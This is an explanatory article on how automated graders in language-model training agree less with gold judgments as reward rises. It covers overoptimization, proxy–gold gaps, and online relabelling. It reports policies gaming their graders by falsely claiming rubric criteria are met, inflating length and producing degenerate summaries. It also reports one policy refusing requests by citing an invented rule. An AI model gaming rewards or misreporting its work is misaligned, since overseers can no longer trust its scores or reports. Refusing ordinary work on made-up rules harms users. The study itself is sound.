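# How agreement between automated graders and experts changes as reward rises during training

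## What does it mean for a grader to agree less with experts during training?

After a language model learns to predict text, developers train it further to answer questions, summarise documents or give advice in ways people find useful. A computer can check the results of arithmetic and programming, but there is no comparable check for a summary or medical advice, so developers use an automated grader instead of having a person read each answer. The grader scores the model's responses, and training changes the model to raise those scores.

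Training a model with an automated grader works only to the extent that the grader's verdicts match those of a competent reader. Developers usually check this agreement before training starts, using responses from a model that hasn't yet been trained with the grader. Training then changes the responses, and agreement may fall. To measure any drop, someone has to have people or a stronger model regrade the trained model's responses and compare their verdicts with the grader's.

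### How a model trains against a grader

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and a saved copy of it from a given training step a checkpoint. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a second language model graded all 16. The training algorithm then adjusted the policy to make responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Training repeats these steps for hundreds of rounds. The score is the algorithm's only measure of quality, so if a response outscores the other 15 because the grader misread it, the algorithm makes that response more likely, just as it would a better answer.

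One common grader is a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences to give a response a numerical score. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post and trained a model to predict the choice. If the two summaries score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Only the difference between scores affects the prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary.

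An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to grade. It may give one overall mark, or it may apply a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one particular prompt. In the standard version the judge decides for each criterion whether the response meets it (c = 1) or not (c = 0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

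Gunjal and colleagues gave "essential" criteria a weight of 1.0, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3. On a rubric with one criterion of each kind, a response that misses only the essential one earns 1.0 out of 2.0 points, for a reward of 0.5. If the judge wrongly credits the essential criterion, the reward doubles to 1.0.

Any such score is a proxy reward. A reward model learns from a limited sample of comparisons, an LLM judge misreads some responses, and a rubric leaves things out. Developers also tend towards weaker graders to save money, because the grader must score every response at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked their training grader with a stronger model. They put its price at 20 times the grader's and could afford it only for periodic evaluation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022)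 connect the problem with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Overoptimization is the stage when the proxy reward still rises while the score from a more trusted source falls.

### Why a check on the starting model may not carry over

In a typical check, *Eat Your Precision* (2026) compared five candidate graders with the majority verdict of three frontier models on 40 medical responses that the policy produced before training. It then used one of the five to grade all its experiments.

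In most rubric experiments, the grader stays fixed throughout training while the responses change. Suppose a grader passes any response containing a sentence that declares the answer complete, and the starting policy writes such a sentence in one response out of 100. This flaw can lower the grader's agreement with experts by at most one percentage point, and a random sample of 40 responses has about a two-in-three chance of including no such response. But responses with the sentence tend to outscore the others in their group, so training makes the sentence more common. Once it appears in half of all responses, the flaw can make up to half of the grader's verdicts wrong.

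Two papers report something close to this. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy increasingly claimed that its responses satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the requested derivation or explanation, and the judge could still score them highly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a medical policy whose answers grew to about four times their original length. Before training, a judge from the training grader's model family passed the answer on 27.5% of physician-written criteria where a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did not. This rose to 44–46% after training.

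Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward models tend to be inaccurate on responses unlike those they learned from, and that training leads the policy towards such responses. A common precaution is to limit how far the policy moves from the starting model. The usual measure of this distance is the KL divergence, which is the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this log ratio from the reward, both to keep the outputs varied and to keep them close to those the reward model had seen.

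A small KL divergence does not guarantee safety, though. Gao and colleagues point out that a small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. They also warn against using KL to compare different optimisation methods, since reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than simply sampling many responses and keeping the one with the highest score.

### Gap, agreement and false credit

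A claim that a grader is "getting worse" may refer to any of several measures. Each compares the grader's verdicts with a gold judgment, the verdict a study treats as its standard. A false credit occurs when the grader marks a criterion as met but it is not met under the gold judgment, and a false rejection is the opposite error.

The agreement rate is the share of items on which the two verdicts coincide, so both kinds of error lower it. The proxy–gold gap is the average proxy score minus the average gold score on the same responses and the same scale. There the two errors cancel, because a false credit raises the grader's total and a false rejection lowers it. For 100 equally weighted verdicts:

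agreement = 100 − (false credits + false rejections)

gap = false credits − false rejections

| Checkpoint | False credits | False rejections | Agreement rate | Proxy–gold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 15 | 5 | 80% | 10 points |
| Later, case A | 20 | 0 | 80% | 20 points |
| Later, case B | 32 | 2 | 66% | 30 points |
| Later, case C | 25 | 15 | 60% | 10 points |

In case A, the gap doubles while agreement stays the same. Researchers who tracked only agreement would report a stable grader, even though every remaining error now favours the policy. In case C, agreement falls by 20 points but the gap doesn't change. Both get worse in case B, but by different amounts. Agreement falls by 14 points and the gap grows by 20, while false credit rises by 17.

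Even before training, graders with similar overall agreement can make different kinds of errors. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared candidate graders with a reference panel of several strong models, whose combined verdict serves as the gold judgment. On medical answers from the starting policy, GPT-5-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 91.0% of criteria and GPT-OSS-20B on 90.4%. But GPT-5-mini wrongly credited 7.7% of criteria and wrongly rejected only 1.4%, while GPT-OSS-20B wrongly credited 5.0% and wrongly rejected 4.5%.

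When nearly all the errors are in the same direction, the gap in pass rates, the false-credit rate and the disagreement rate are similar, so the distinction between them matters less. After 600 training steps on medical prompts, Yang and colleagues' grader marked 87.7% of criteria as met and their stronger model marked 48.7%, a gap of 39.0 points. False credits made up 41.5% of the grader's verdicts and false rejections 2.5%, so the two models disagreed on 44.0% of verdicts and agreed on 56.0%.

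A false-credit rate is also ambiguous unless its denominator is stated. Suppose that the responses at the early checkpoint in the table truly meet 50 of the 100 criteria. The grader credits 60, and its 15 false credits are 15% of all verdicts, 25% of the credited criteria, or 30% of the unmet ones. Mahmoud and colleagues use a still narrower denominator, counting only criteria that the grader has begun to credit since the previous checkpoint. Their "exploitation rate" is the weighted share of these that every panel member rejects. It helps show what training is currently teaching the policy, but an exploitation rate of 50% does not mean that the grader and the panel agree half the time.

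Agreement can change even when the grader's error rates stay the same. If the grader keeps its error rates from that early checkpoint, 30% on unmet criteria and 10% on met ones, while the policy improves until it meets 80 of the 100 criteria, the grader makes 6 false credits and 8 false rejections, and agreement rises from 80% to 86%. A wider gap between the proxy and gold scores also doesn't prove that the responses have become worse. If the gold score rises from 50 to 60 while the proxy score rises from 60 to 80, the gap doubles, but the policy has still improved, so this isn't overoptimization, which requires the gold score to fall.

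Reward models give no met-or-not-met verdicts, so agreement for them usually means the share of pairs in which the reward model and the gold judgment prefer the same response. To measure the gap, the two sets of scores need a common zero. Gao and colleagues shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, which makes the gap zero at the start of training. Some studies, including *Eat Your Precision*, report a correlation instead. A correlation cannot reveal a uniform gap, because it stays the same if a grader adds the same amount to every score.

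### Who supplies the gold judgment

These results all depend on the standard of comparison, which often isn't the judgment of actual experts. Gao and colleagues used no people because they needed more labels than they could afford to collect. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard, used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained other reward models, most of them far smaller, on those labels to serve as graders. With this synthetic standard, experimenters can measure the gap between the grader and the gold model at any step, and can vary the grader's size or training data. The gap also can't come from a difference between two sets of values, because the grader learned from the gold model's own labels. However, the design can't establish whether a person would share the gold model's preferences.

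The gold model can also make the same mistake as the grader. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b both to label the graders' training data and to evaluate the policies. One policy learned to refuse the user's request, cite an invented rule against it and praise its own refusal. The grader scored these responses near the maximum and gpt-oss-120b also scored them highly, so their agreement was not evidence that the grader was right.

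Most of the recent rubric studies instead compare the grader with a stronger model, the gold judge, that had no part in training. This shows, at many checkpoints, which criteria the grader marks as met and the gold judge does not. But two models may differ in strictness from the start. On the same physician-written criteria, the untrained model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scored 54.1 according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 33.7 according to GPT-5.6-luna, so the size of any gap depends heavily on the choice of gold judge. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret only how the two sets of scores diverge during training. They argue that a constant bias in either model cannot make the gold judge's scores fall while the grader's rise. That seems right, but they concede that the argument fails if the gold judge's own errors change as the policy changes, just as the grader's can.

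These stronger models agreed fairly well with experts in two checks, but neither check used answers from the trained policies, so they do not settle the matter. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their panel members on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The members scored 79.4 to 81.3 against medical and science experts on a 100-point measure (macro-F1) that gives pass and fail verdicts equal weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used a benchmark's existing set of graded responses. On a similar measure of agreement with physicians, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

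Human labelers or experts come closest to what the grader is supposed to stand for, but they often disagree with each other on the same items. Their rate of agreement is the expert ceiling. In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons and researchers agreed with one another on 73%, so a grader that matched a researcher three times in four would have little room left to improve. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which human evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, even with unlimited time, and they note that people can approve a wrong answer because it sounds confident. Human gold judgments therefore show whether people approve of a response, which may not be the same as whether it is correct. They are also expensive, so they are usually collected at only a few checkpoints.

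Only a few studies have had people grade the outputs of trained policies. Stiennon and colleagues did so for summaries. Mahmoud and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used models instead, so the declines they report are declines in agreement with another model.

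## What happened when people re-labelled the outputs of trained summarisers?

The largest policy in Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 summarisation experiments had only 6.7 billion parameters, but their labelers judged both how good each trained policy was and which summary in a pair was better.

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. They started with a supervised model, which had learned to imitate the summaries that Reddit users write of their own posts. They then trained this model, called the policy, with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning (RL) algorithm, to raise its score from a reward model. Labellers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters (1.3B) to the Reddit users' own (the reference summaries) 61% of the time, compared with 43% for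 a supervised model ten times as large.

### Preference rose, then fell

Those figures come from moderate training. To find out how much further a policy could go, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with different KL penalties against an earlier 1.3B version of their reward model. A smaller penalty let a policy move further from the supervised model. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

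Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries, according to the labelers. As optimisation increased, their preference fell below what the reward model predicted. Eventually, policies with higher reward model scores produced summaries that people liked less.

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues counted the labels in the dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released. The dataset includes six policies trained against this reward model, with KL divergences of 2, 6, 9, 22, 69 and 260 from the supervised model. These appear to be the policies on the curve. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with the references between 740 and 1,084 times, so the standard error of each win rate is below two percentage points and the downturn is unlikely to be due to chance.

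A KL divergence of 250 is very large for such short texts. The summaries had at most 48 tokens, so the divergence was at least 5.2 per token, and a typical token was at least 180 times as likely under the trained policy as under the supervised model. The 6.7B policy used for the main results had a KL divergence of only 14, which makes a typical token in a 40-token summary about 1.4 times as likely.

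The eight summaries that Stiennon and colleagues printed from the most heavily optimised policy are very similar. All eight contain a triple question mark, the misspelt phrase "negatively effecting" and the word "pls", and six describe someone as acting "stubbornly". For a post about a landlord who had left a fridge broken for a month, the policy produced a summary in which the landlord "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Stiennon and colleagues say the summaries are low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies but still convey the rough gist of the post.

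Another of their tests suggests where the pleas for help came from. They added "What should I do?" to the end of reference summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories. The question doesn't belong there, because the writers aren't asking for advice. A 1.3B reward model scored the altered summary above the original in about 66% of cases, and a 6.7B reward model did so in about 26%.

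This is good evidence that a reward model's scores can diverge from the judgements of the people it was trained on, because people judged the outputs directly. It covers only one reward model, though, and each policy on the curve came from its own training run. The curve therefore shows how preference changes with distance from the starting model, but gives little indication of the training step at which preference would start to fall in a single run. The reward model was also trained on little optimised text. Of its roughly 47,000 training comparisons, 2,599 involved an RL policy, and that policy had barely moved from the starting model (KL 1.8).

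### Later studies of the same pattern

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, found a similar rise and fall on the broader task of following everyday instructions. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, on 10,000 example answers. Crowdworkers compared pairs of this model's answers to another 10,000 instructions, and a reward model learned from their choices. They then ran PPO for 390 steps. To rate a policy, crowdworkers compared its answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

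The best PPO policy won 55.1% of these comparisons, up from 44.3% for the starting model, with a standard error of 1.7 points on each figure. But performance typically peaked after only 40 to 80 steps, and beyond a certain point, policies that the reward model scored higher won less often. The same limit appeared without any training when Dubois and colleagues sampled many answers from the starting model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. With people judging, the best of 16 answers won 51% of the time and the best of 1,024 won 50.7%.

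Longer answers may explain some of the early gain. Answers averaged 278 characters before PPO and 683 after 40 steps, and crowdworkers chose the longer of two answers 62% of the time. By step 200 the average had fallen to 496, so increasing length doesn't seem to explain the later decline.

This is a cleaner test than the summarisation work in one respect, because the reward model learned only from the starting model's answers and nobody updated it as the policy changed. However, the published results are win rates for whole policies. They show that a higher score stopped meaning a better policy, but not how often the reward model and a crowdworker would choose the same answer from a pair.

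Dubois and colleagues also asked people to rate policies trained on simulated labels. The labels came from 13 simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models with different prompts, instead of crowdworkers. The researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. In the simulated annotators' ratings, PPO raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%. But when people rated the best PPO policy trained this way, it won 43% of the time, no better than the starting model's 44%.

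Dubois and colleagues suspected that inconsistent human labels make a reward model easier to overoptimise. A held-out crowdworker disagreed with the majority of three others about 35% of the time, while a single GPT-4 prompt disagreed with its own majority 10% of the time. Policies trained on GPT-4's labels showed no downturn, but GPT-4 also judged those policies, so this is not direct evidence of human preference. People did prefer a policy trained on the GPT-4 labels to one trained on the noisy simulated labels, with win rates of 50% and 43%. In a further test with the best-of-many method, the downturn appeared when 25% of labels were wrong but not at 17.5%.

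*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that noise is the whole problem. A reward model with limited capacity can't fit every response perfectly, so training finds the fit that works best on the responses in its data. Once the policy writes different responses, a different fit would work better, and even unlimited labels on the old responses would not produce it. More labels of the same kind would eventually solve a problem caused only by noise, because random errors average out. Both explanations fit the curves above, and the human ratings don't distinguish between them.

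Huang and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with open models, but with GPT-3.5 as the judge instead of people. They ran PPO with four random seeds at each of three model sizes. Two of the 1B runs moved far from their starting model, to KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and got higher rewards. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best 6.9B policy. The two failed policies had learned to run words together without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

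The KL penalty coefficient was 0.05, the same as in Stiennon and colleagues' main runs, where the policies stopped at 14 and 18, so the same setting can evidently permit very different amounts of drift. But the failed runs are weak evidence that the grader got worse, because the 1B reward model was poor from the start. It agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of preference pairs, which is worse than chance, while the 2.8B and 6.9B reward models agreed on 73% and 77%. The 1B model agreed with human labels more often, at 63%, which is also a reason not to treat GPT-3.5 as a substitute for the labelers.

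### Agreement on pairs from the same policy

A win rate can fall even if the reward model still ranks individual summaries well, because the model might overrate every summary from an overoptimised policy and still pick the better of any two of them. Stiennon and colleagues measured ranking separately. They drew two summaries of the same post from the same policy, asked labelers which was better, and checked how often each automated measure agreed. Because both summaries came from one policy, a measure could not do well just by favouring summaries from the better policy.

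The table compares pairs of summaries from the 6.7B supervised model with pairs from the 6.7B RL policy, which was trained with the 6.7B reward model. ROUGE is an older measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with the reference. The log-probability measure picks the summary to which the supervised model assigns a higher probability, and the length measure picks the longer one. Standard errors are in brackets, and those for the drops assume that the two sets of pairs are independent.

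| Agreement of labelers with | Supervised model's pairs | RL policy's pairs | Drop in points | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7B reward model | 69.7% (1.1) | 62.3% (2.1) | 7.4 (2.4) | 2.8 to 12.0 |
| 1.3B reward model | 67.5% (1.1) | 57.4% (2.0) | 10.1 (2.3) | 5.6 to 14.6 |
| ROUGE | 56.9% (0.6) | 49.9% (2.1) | 7.0 (2.2) | 2.7 to 11.3 |
| Log-probability (6.7B) | 54.3% (1.2) | 47.3% (2.2) | 7.0 (2.5) | 2.1 to 11.9 |
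| Length | 56.9% (0.6) | 55.8% (2.2) | 1.1 (2.3) | −3.4 to 5.6 |
| Another labeler | 70.8% (2.6) | 60.4% (5.9) | 10.4 (6.4) | −2.2 to 23.0 |

Both reward models agreed with people less on the RL policy's summaries. The 6.7B model's agreement fell from 19.7 points above chance (50%) to 12.3, and the 1.3B model's fell from 17.5 to 7.4. ROUGE lost its small advantage over chance.

The policy had improved, so this drop in agreement was not overoptimization. Labelers preferred the 6.7B RL policy's summaries to the references about 65% of the time, even after Stiennon and colleagues corrected for the policy's longer summaries. A grader's agreement with people can therefore fall by several points even when training succeeds by people's own judgment.

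It is also unclear whether the policy had learned to exploit its grader, the 6.7B reward model. If it had found tricks specific to that model, agreement should have fallen most for that model. But in the point estimates, agreement fell at least as much for the 1.3B reward model, which was not used to train this policy, and about as much for ROUGE. The two reward models were trained on the same labels and may share weaknesses, so a trick that works on one could work on the other, but this would not explain the drop for ROUGE. The similar drops suggest a common cause, and the obvious candidate is that pairs from the RL policy were harder for any judge to tell apart.

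The two reward models also agreed with each other less on the RL policy's pairs (71.4%) than on the supervised model's (78.8%), a drop of 7.4 points with a standard error of 2.2. On both sets of pairs, they agreed with each other more than either agreed with the labelers, so a second reward model trained on the same labels is a poor substitute for asking people.

The measured drop probably understates the drop for a grader that was never trained on optimised text. By this stage Stiennon and colleagues had trained their reward models on about 64,700 comparisons, of which 14,680 (23%) involved an RL policy. In 8,665 of those, both summaries came from the same RL policy, as in the test. These policies were smaller (1.3B parameters) than the one in the test, but their KL divergences from the starting point (3.8, 9.4 and 19.0) were similar to the test policy's 14.

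### How much of the drop could come from harder comparisons?

The drop is hard to interpret because labelers also agreed with each other less often, on 60.4% of the RL policy's pairs compared with 70.8% of the supervised model's (last row of the table). When labelers agree less with each other, a grader's agreement with any one of them will usually fall too, even if the grader is as good as before.

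A simple model shows why. Suppose that the true difference in quality between two summaries varies from pair to pair, with mean zero and variance s². Each of two judges sees the true difference plus an independent error with variance t², and picks whichever summary looks better. What the first judge sees then has a correlation of s²/(s² + t²) with what the second judge sees. If all these quantities follow normal distributions, the chance that both judges pick the same summary is:

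agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(s²/(s² + t²))/π

When s equals t, the correlation is 0.5 and the judges agree 66.7% of the time. If training makes the policy's summaries more alike in quality, so that s halves, the correlation drops to 0.2 and agreement to 56.4%. This happens because the true differences are now smaller relative to the judges' errors, even though neither judge has become less careful.

There are signs that this happened. Stiennon and colleagues name pairs from a single RL policy as the hardest comparisons in the project, on which even the researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time. On pairs from the 1.3B supervised model they had agreed 73% of the time. The quality ratings point the same way. The 6.7B RL policy earned the top overall mark, 7 out of 7, for 45% of its summaries, and the supervised model for 20%. If marks were independent, both summaries in a pair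 would earn the top mark about 20% of the time for the RL policy and 4% of the time for the supervised model. (Those ratings used each model's most predictable outputs, while the agreement tests used more varied ones, so this is only a rough guide.)

The same model can estimate how much of the grader's drop this would produce. If the grader's own error has variance u², its correlation with a labeler is:

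s² / √((s² + t²)(s² + u²))

The starting values come from the agreement rates on the supervised model's pairs. Labelers agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, which implies that s is about 1.25 times t. The 6.7B reward model agreed with them 69.7% of the time, which implies that u is about 1.12 times t. On the RL policy's pairs, the 60.4% agreement between labelers would mean that s had shrunk to about 0.69 times t. If nothing else changed, the reward model's agreement with labelers should then fall to 59.6%. The observed figure was 62.3%, slightly higher than predicted.

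The same calculation predicts 58.1% for the 1.3B reward model, against an observed 57.4%. For ROUGE it predicts 52.8%, against an observed 49.9% with a standard error of 2.1. If these figures are taken at face value, the fall in agreement between labelers could account for the entire drop in the 6.7B reward model, 9.4 points of the 10.1-point drop in the 1.3B reward model, and more than half of the drop in ROUGE.

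But the agreement rate between labelers on the RL policy's pairs is very uncertain. Its standard error is 5.9 points, which is what about 70 independent pairs would give. The 95% interval for the change in the ceiling runs from a slight rise to a fall of 23 points. That interval includes no change, which would mean that harder comparisons explain none of the reward model's 7.4-point drop and that the reward model really did get worse at ranking this policy's summaries. It also includes a fall of 7.6 points, from 70.8% to 63.2%, which would mean that harder comparisons explain the whole drop.

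The ceiling could also be lower because labelers made more errors, even if the summaries differed as much as before. With larger labeler errors and s unchanged, the model predicts that the 6.7B reward model's agreement would fall to 63.8%, which is also close to the observed 62.3%. But it predicts 62.4% for the 1.3B reward model and 55.0% for ROUGE, both about five points above what Stiennon and colleagues observed. To check whether the labelers' standards had changed, they included comparisons between the supervised model and the references in most batches. The labelers' preferences on these stayed roughly constant, which is evidence against a general shift in how they judged, but they may still have found the RL policy's summaries harder to judge.

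The calculation assumes that judges make errors independently, which is false for at least one pair, the two reward models. If their errors were independent, they should have agreed on about 67% of the supervised model's pairs, but they agreed on 78.8%. They must share errors, presumably because they were trained on the same labels. Reward models might also share errors with labelers, such as rating longer summaries too highly, and the predictions above would then be somewhat off.

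An agreement rate of 62.3% could arise because the summaries are nearly equal in quality or because the grader consistently rewards a flaw that people can see. The right response to a drop in agreement depends on the cause. When two summaries are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one does little harm, and a better grader would barely raise the agreement rate. But if the grader is rewarding a visible flaw, training will spread the flaw, and the grader needs repair.

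More labels would help distinguish these cases. Huang and colleagues counted 670 pairs from this RL policy and 1,828 from the 6.7B supervised model in the released dataset's validation set. Two independent labels on every pair would reduce the standard error of the drop in the ceiling from 6.4 points to about 2.2, enough to tell a 7.6-point drop from no drop.

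## Does agreement hold up when human labels keep being collected during training?

If a reward model misjudges a trained policy because it learned from an earlier model's responses, an obvious remedy is to have people label some of the new responses and then retrain the reward model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all did this in early work on summarisers and chat assistants. In their comparisons, people mostly preferred policies trained with fresh labels to those trained without them. It is less clear whether the reward models kept agreeing with people, because most published measurements compare policies with each other and don't track a grader's accuracy across policies.

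### The online loop

Researchers call this online data collection. In the offline version, all the labels come from the starting model's responses. The online loop has four steps:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. People choose the best response to each prompt.
3. The researchers retrain the reward model on the new labels, usually together with the old ones.
4. The policy trains against the new reward model for a while, and the loop starts again.

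Before retraining, researchers can also use the new labels to test the grader by checking how often the existing reward model picks the response that people picked. If they keep some of the new labels out of retraining, they can see whether retraining raises that rate. As with Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, though, a lower rate on newer pairs may be partly because the pairs are harder.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, ran a very tight version of this loop with GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters. Labelers chose the best of four responses, and each policy trained on 2 million responses in total. The researchers set the number of labels they needed before the policy's nth response with this formula:

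labels needed = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

N₀ is the number of labels collected before training and N is the final total. Halfway through training, the last bracket equals 0.75, so three quarters of the additional labels were due by then. Training paused whenever the labelers fell behind. The researchers trained the reward model once at the start and retrained it 19 times at equally spaced label counts, so about three quarters of the retrainings fell in the first half of training. Each time, they started from the original language model and used every label collected so far.

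### Did fresh labels produce better policies?

Collecting new labels during training made no clear difference when the task was to continue a passage of fiction in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. With 5,000 labels each, people preferred the online policy's text to the offline policy's 50% of the time for cheerfulness and 52% for description. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks need very little data. They also held the policies at KL divergences of 10 and 6 from the starting model, so the responses may not have changed enough for old labels to become a problem.

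In summarisation, people preferred the online policy to the offline one 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles, with each policy trained on 60,000 labels. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts.) The offline policy for Reddit posts often wrote inaccurate summaries. But each figure compares a single pair of training runs, and runs varied a lot. On the Reddit task, an online policy trained on 60,000 labels lost to one trained on 30,000 by 60% to 40%. More labels should not make a policy worse, yet this gap is nearly as large as the online policy's advantage over the offline one. The similar results on two datasets make chance a less likely explanation, but two pairs of runs cannot rule it out.

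Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested training with newly collected labels on a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant. Crowdworkers talked to the models and chose between two responses at each turn. For about five weeks, the researchers trained new reward models and policies roughly once a week and gave the policies to the crowdworkers.

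One experiment separated the effect of fresher labels from the effect of more labels by training two reward models on datasets of equal size. The first learned from about 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses. The second learned from about 15,000 of these, plus 15,000 comparisons of responses that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several and 15,000 comparisons of responses from the online policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second reward model.

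This is better evidence than the summarisation result, because the two runs used the same settings and crowdworkers compared them at several points in training. The comparison still does not isolate the effect of the online labels, which made up only a third of the mixture. Bai and colleagues also warn that their crowdworkers probably improved as the project went on, so the later labels may have been more careful as well as more recent.

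### Reward-model accuracy on newer responses

Improvement in a policy does not show that its grader stayed accurate. Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model, trained on all the data, on held-out comparisons from each stage. It agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between responses from the starting model, 70% of those from best-of-several sampling, and 67% of those from the online policies.

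Even after training on fresh labels, the reward model was 7 points less accurate on the newest policies' responses. The figures compare one reward model's accuracy on three sets of responses, so they don't measure a decline over time. Bai and colleagues attribute the gap to better responses being harder to tell apart. The online comparisons were also the scarcest, at 22,000 of the 118,000 about helpfulness. To work out how much of the gap comes from harder pairs and how much from a weaker grader, we would need to know how often crowdworkers agree with each other on each set.

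*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, shows how much agreement can depend on the difficulty of the pairs. Labelers chose the better of two responses and recorded how much better it was. The reward model for helpfulness agreed with them on 80.7% of pairs rated "significantly better", 67.5% of those rated "better", 60.9% of those rated "slightly better" and 54.7% of those rated "negligibly better" or unsure. If a tenth of all pairs moved from the first group to the last, overall agreement would fall by 2.6 percentage points without any change in the reward model.

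*Llama 2* is also a source for the claim that reward models go stale. Meta's researchers collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones with the latest policy before each new round of tuning. Their stated reason is that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it does not see the new policy's responses. They cite earlier work for this claim but do not support it with a measurement of an old reward model on a new policy's responses.

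They did check whether their reward models had drifted away from human preferences as the policies trained against them. They saw no divergence when they compared these models with a more general reward model trained on public datasets. They suggest that the regular updates may have helped, but they had no run without updates for comparison.

Other results in the report suggest that the in-house reward models scored Meta's own policies somewhat too highly. They favoured the latest Llama 2 model over ChatGPT by a larger margin than GPT-4 did, though GPT-4 still preferred it more than 60% of the time. On a different set of prompts, people chose the largest Llama 2 model 36% of the time, called 31.5% of comparisons ties and chose ChatGPT in the rest. Because the prompts differed, these results are only loosely comparable, and a single comparison cannot show whether the overscoring grew during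 training.

Bai and colleagues measured a growing gap during training, but between two reward models. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of them. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores until it had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores. The gap was smaller for larger reward models.

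This test needs no new labels, but as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, it misses any errors that the two reward models share. Stiennon and colleagues' reward models seem to have shared some errors, so the gap between two such models is probably smaller than the gap between either model and people.

Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare saved checkpoints of their online policies. The policies improved a lot during training, but by less than the reward model's scores predicted. Much of this gap arose because the policy added one response to a conversation written by other models during training, while in the crowdworkers' tests the competing policies wrote the whole conversation. A significant part of the gap disappeared when the reward model scored the crowdworkers' conversations. Using only the reward model's choice between each pair, instead of its scores, made little further difference.

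The rest of the gap is the most direct evidence here that a grader updated with fresh labels can still overrate the policy it trains. The reward model and the crowdworkers rated the same conversations, and the reward model had already been trained on the online labels. However, the published comparison is between ratings of whole checkpoints, so it doesn't show how often they agreed on individual choices.

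### Why a reward model goes out of date

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the problem as covariate shift, in which a model's inputs change while the correct answer for each input stays the same. Here the inputs are the policy's responses, and the correct answers are people's preferences.

Suppose readers prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, and a simple reward model can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better". The starting policy writes answers of 50 to 150 words, so the reward model learns "longer is better" and ranks every pair correctly. Training then pushes the policy to answers of 250 to 350 words, where the same rule ranks every pair incorrectly. Even a million more labels on the short answers would not change the rule, but a few on the long answers would reverse it.

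The general argument has the same form. Let L(θ) be a reward model's average error on the current policy's pairs when its parameters are θ. With unlimited labels on the starting policy's responses, training finds θ₁, the best parameters for those responses. If θ₂ is the best choice for the current policy's responses, then by definition:

L(θ₁) ≥ L(θ₂)

The two sides are equal when the policy has not changed. They would also be equal if the reward model could represent people's preferences perfectly, because the same parameters would then be best everywhere. The argument therefore depends on the reward model being too simple for its task, and it does not establish how large the loss is in practice.

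Results from Bai and colleagues fit this account. To find their models' weaknesses, they had asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful responses and choose the more harmful of each pair, so the data contained few examples of good replies to difficult requests. In one run, the policy's harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range in that data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within their own range. Many policies from this stage of the project recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

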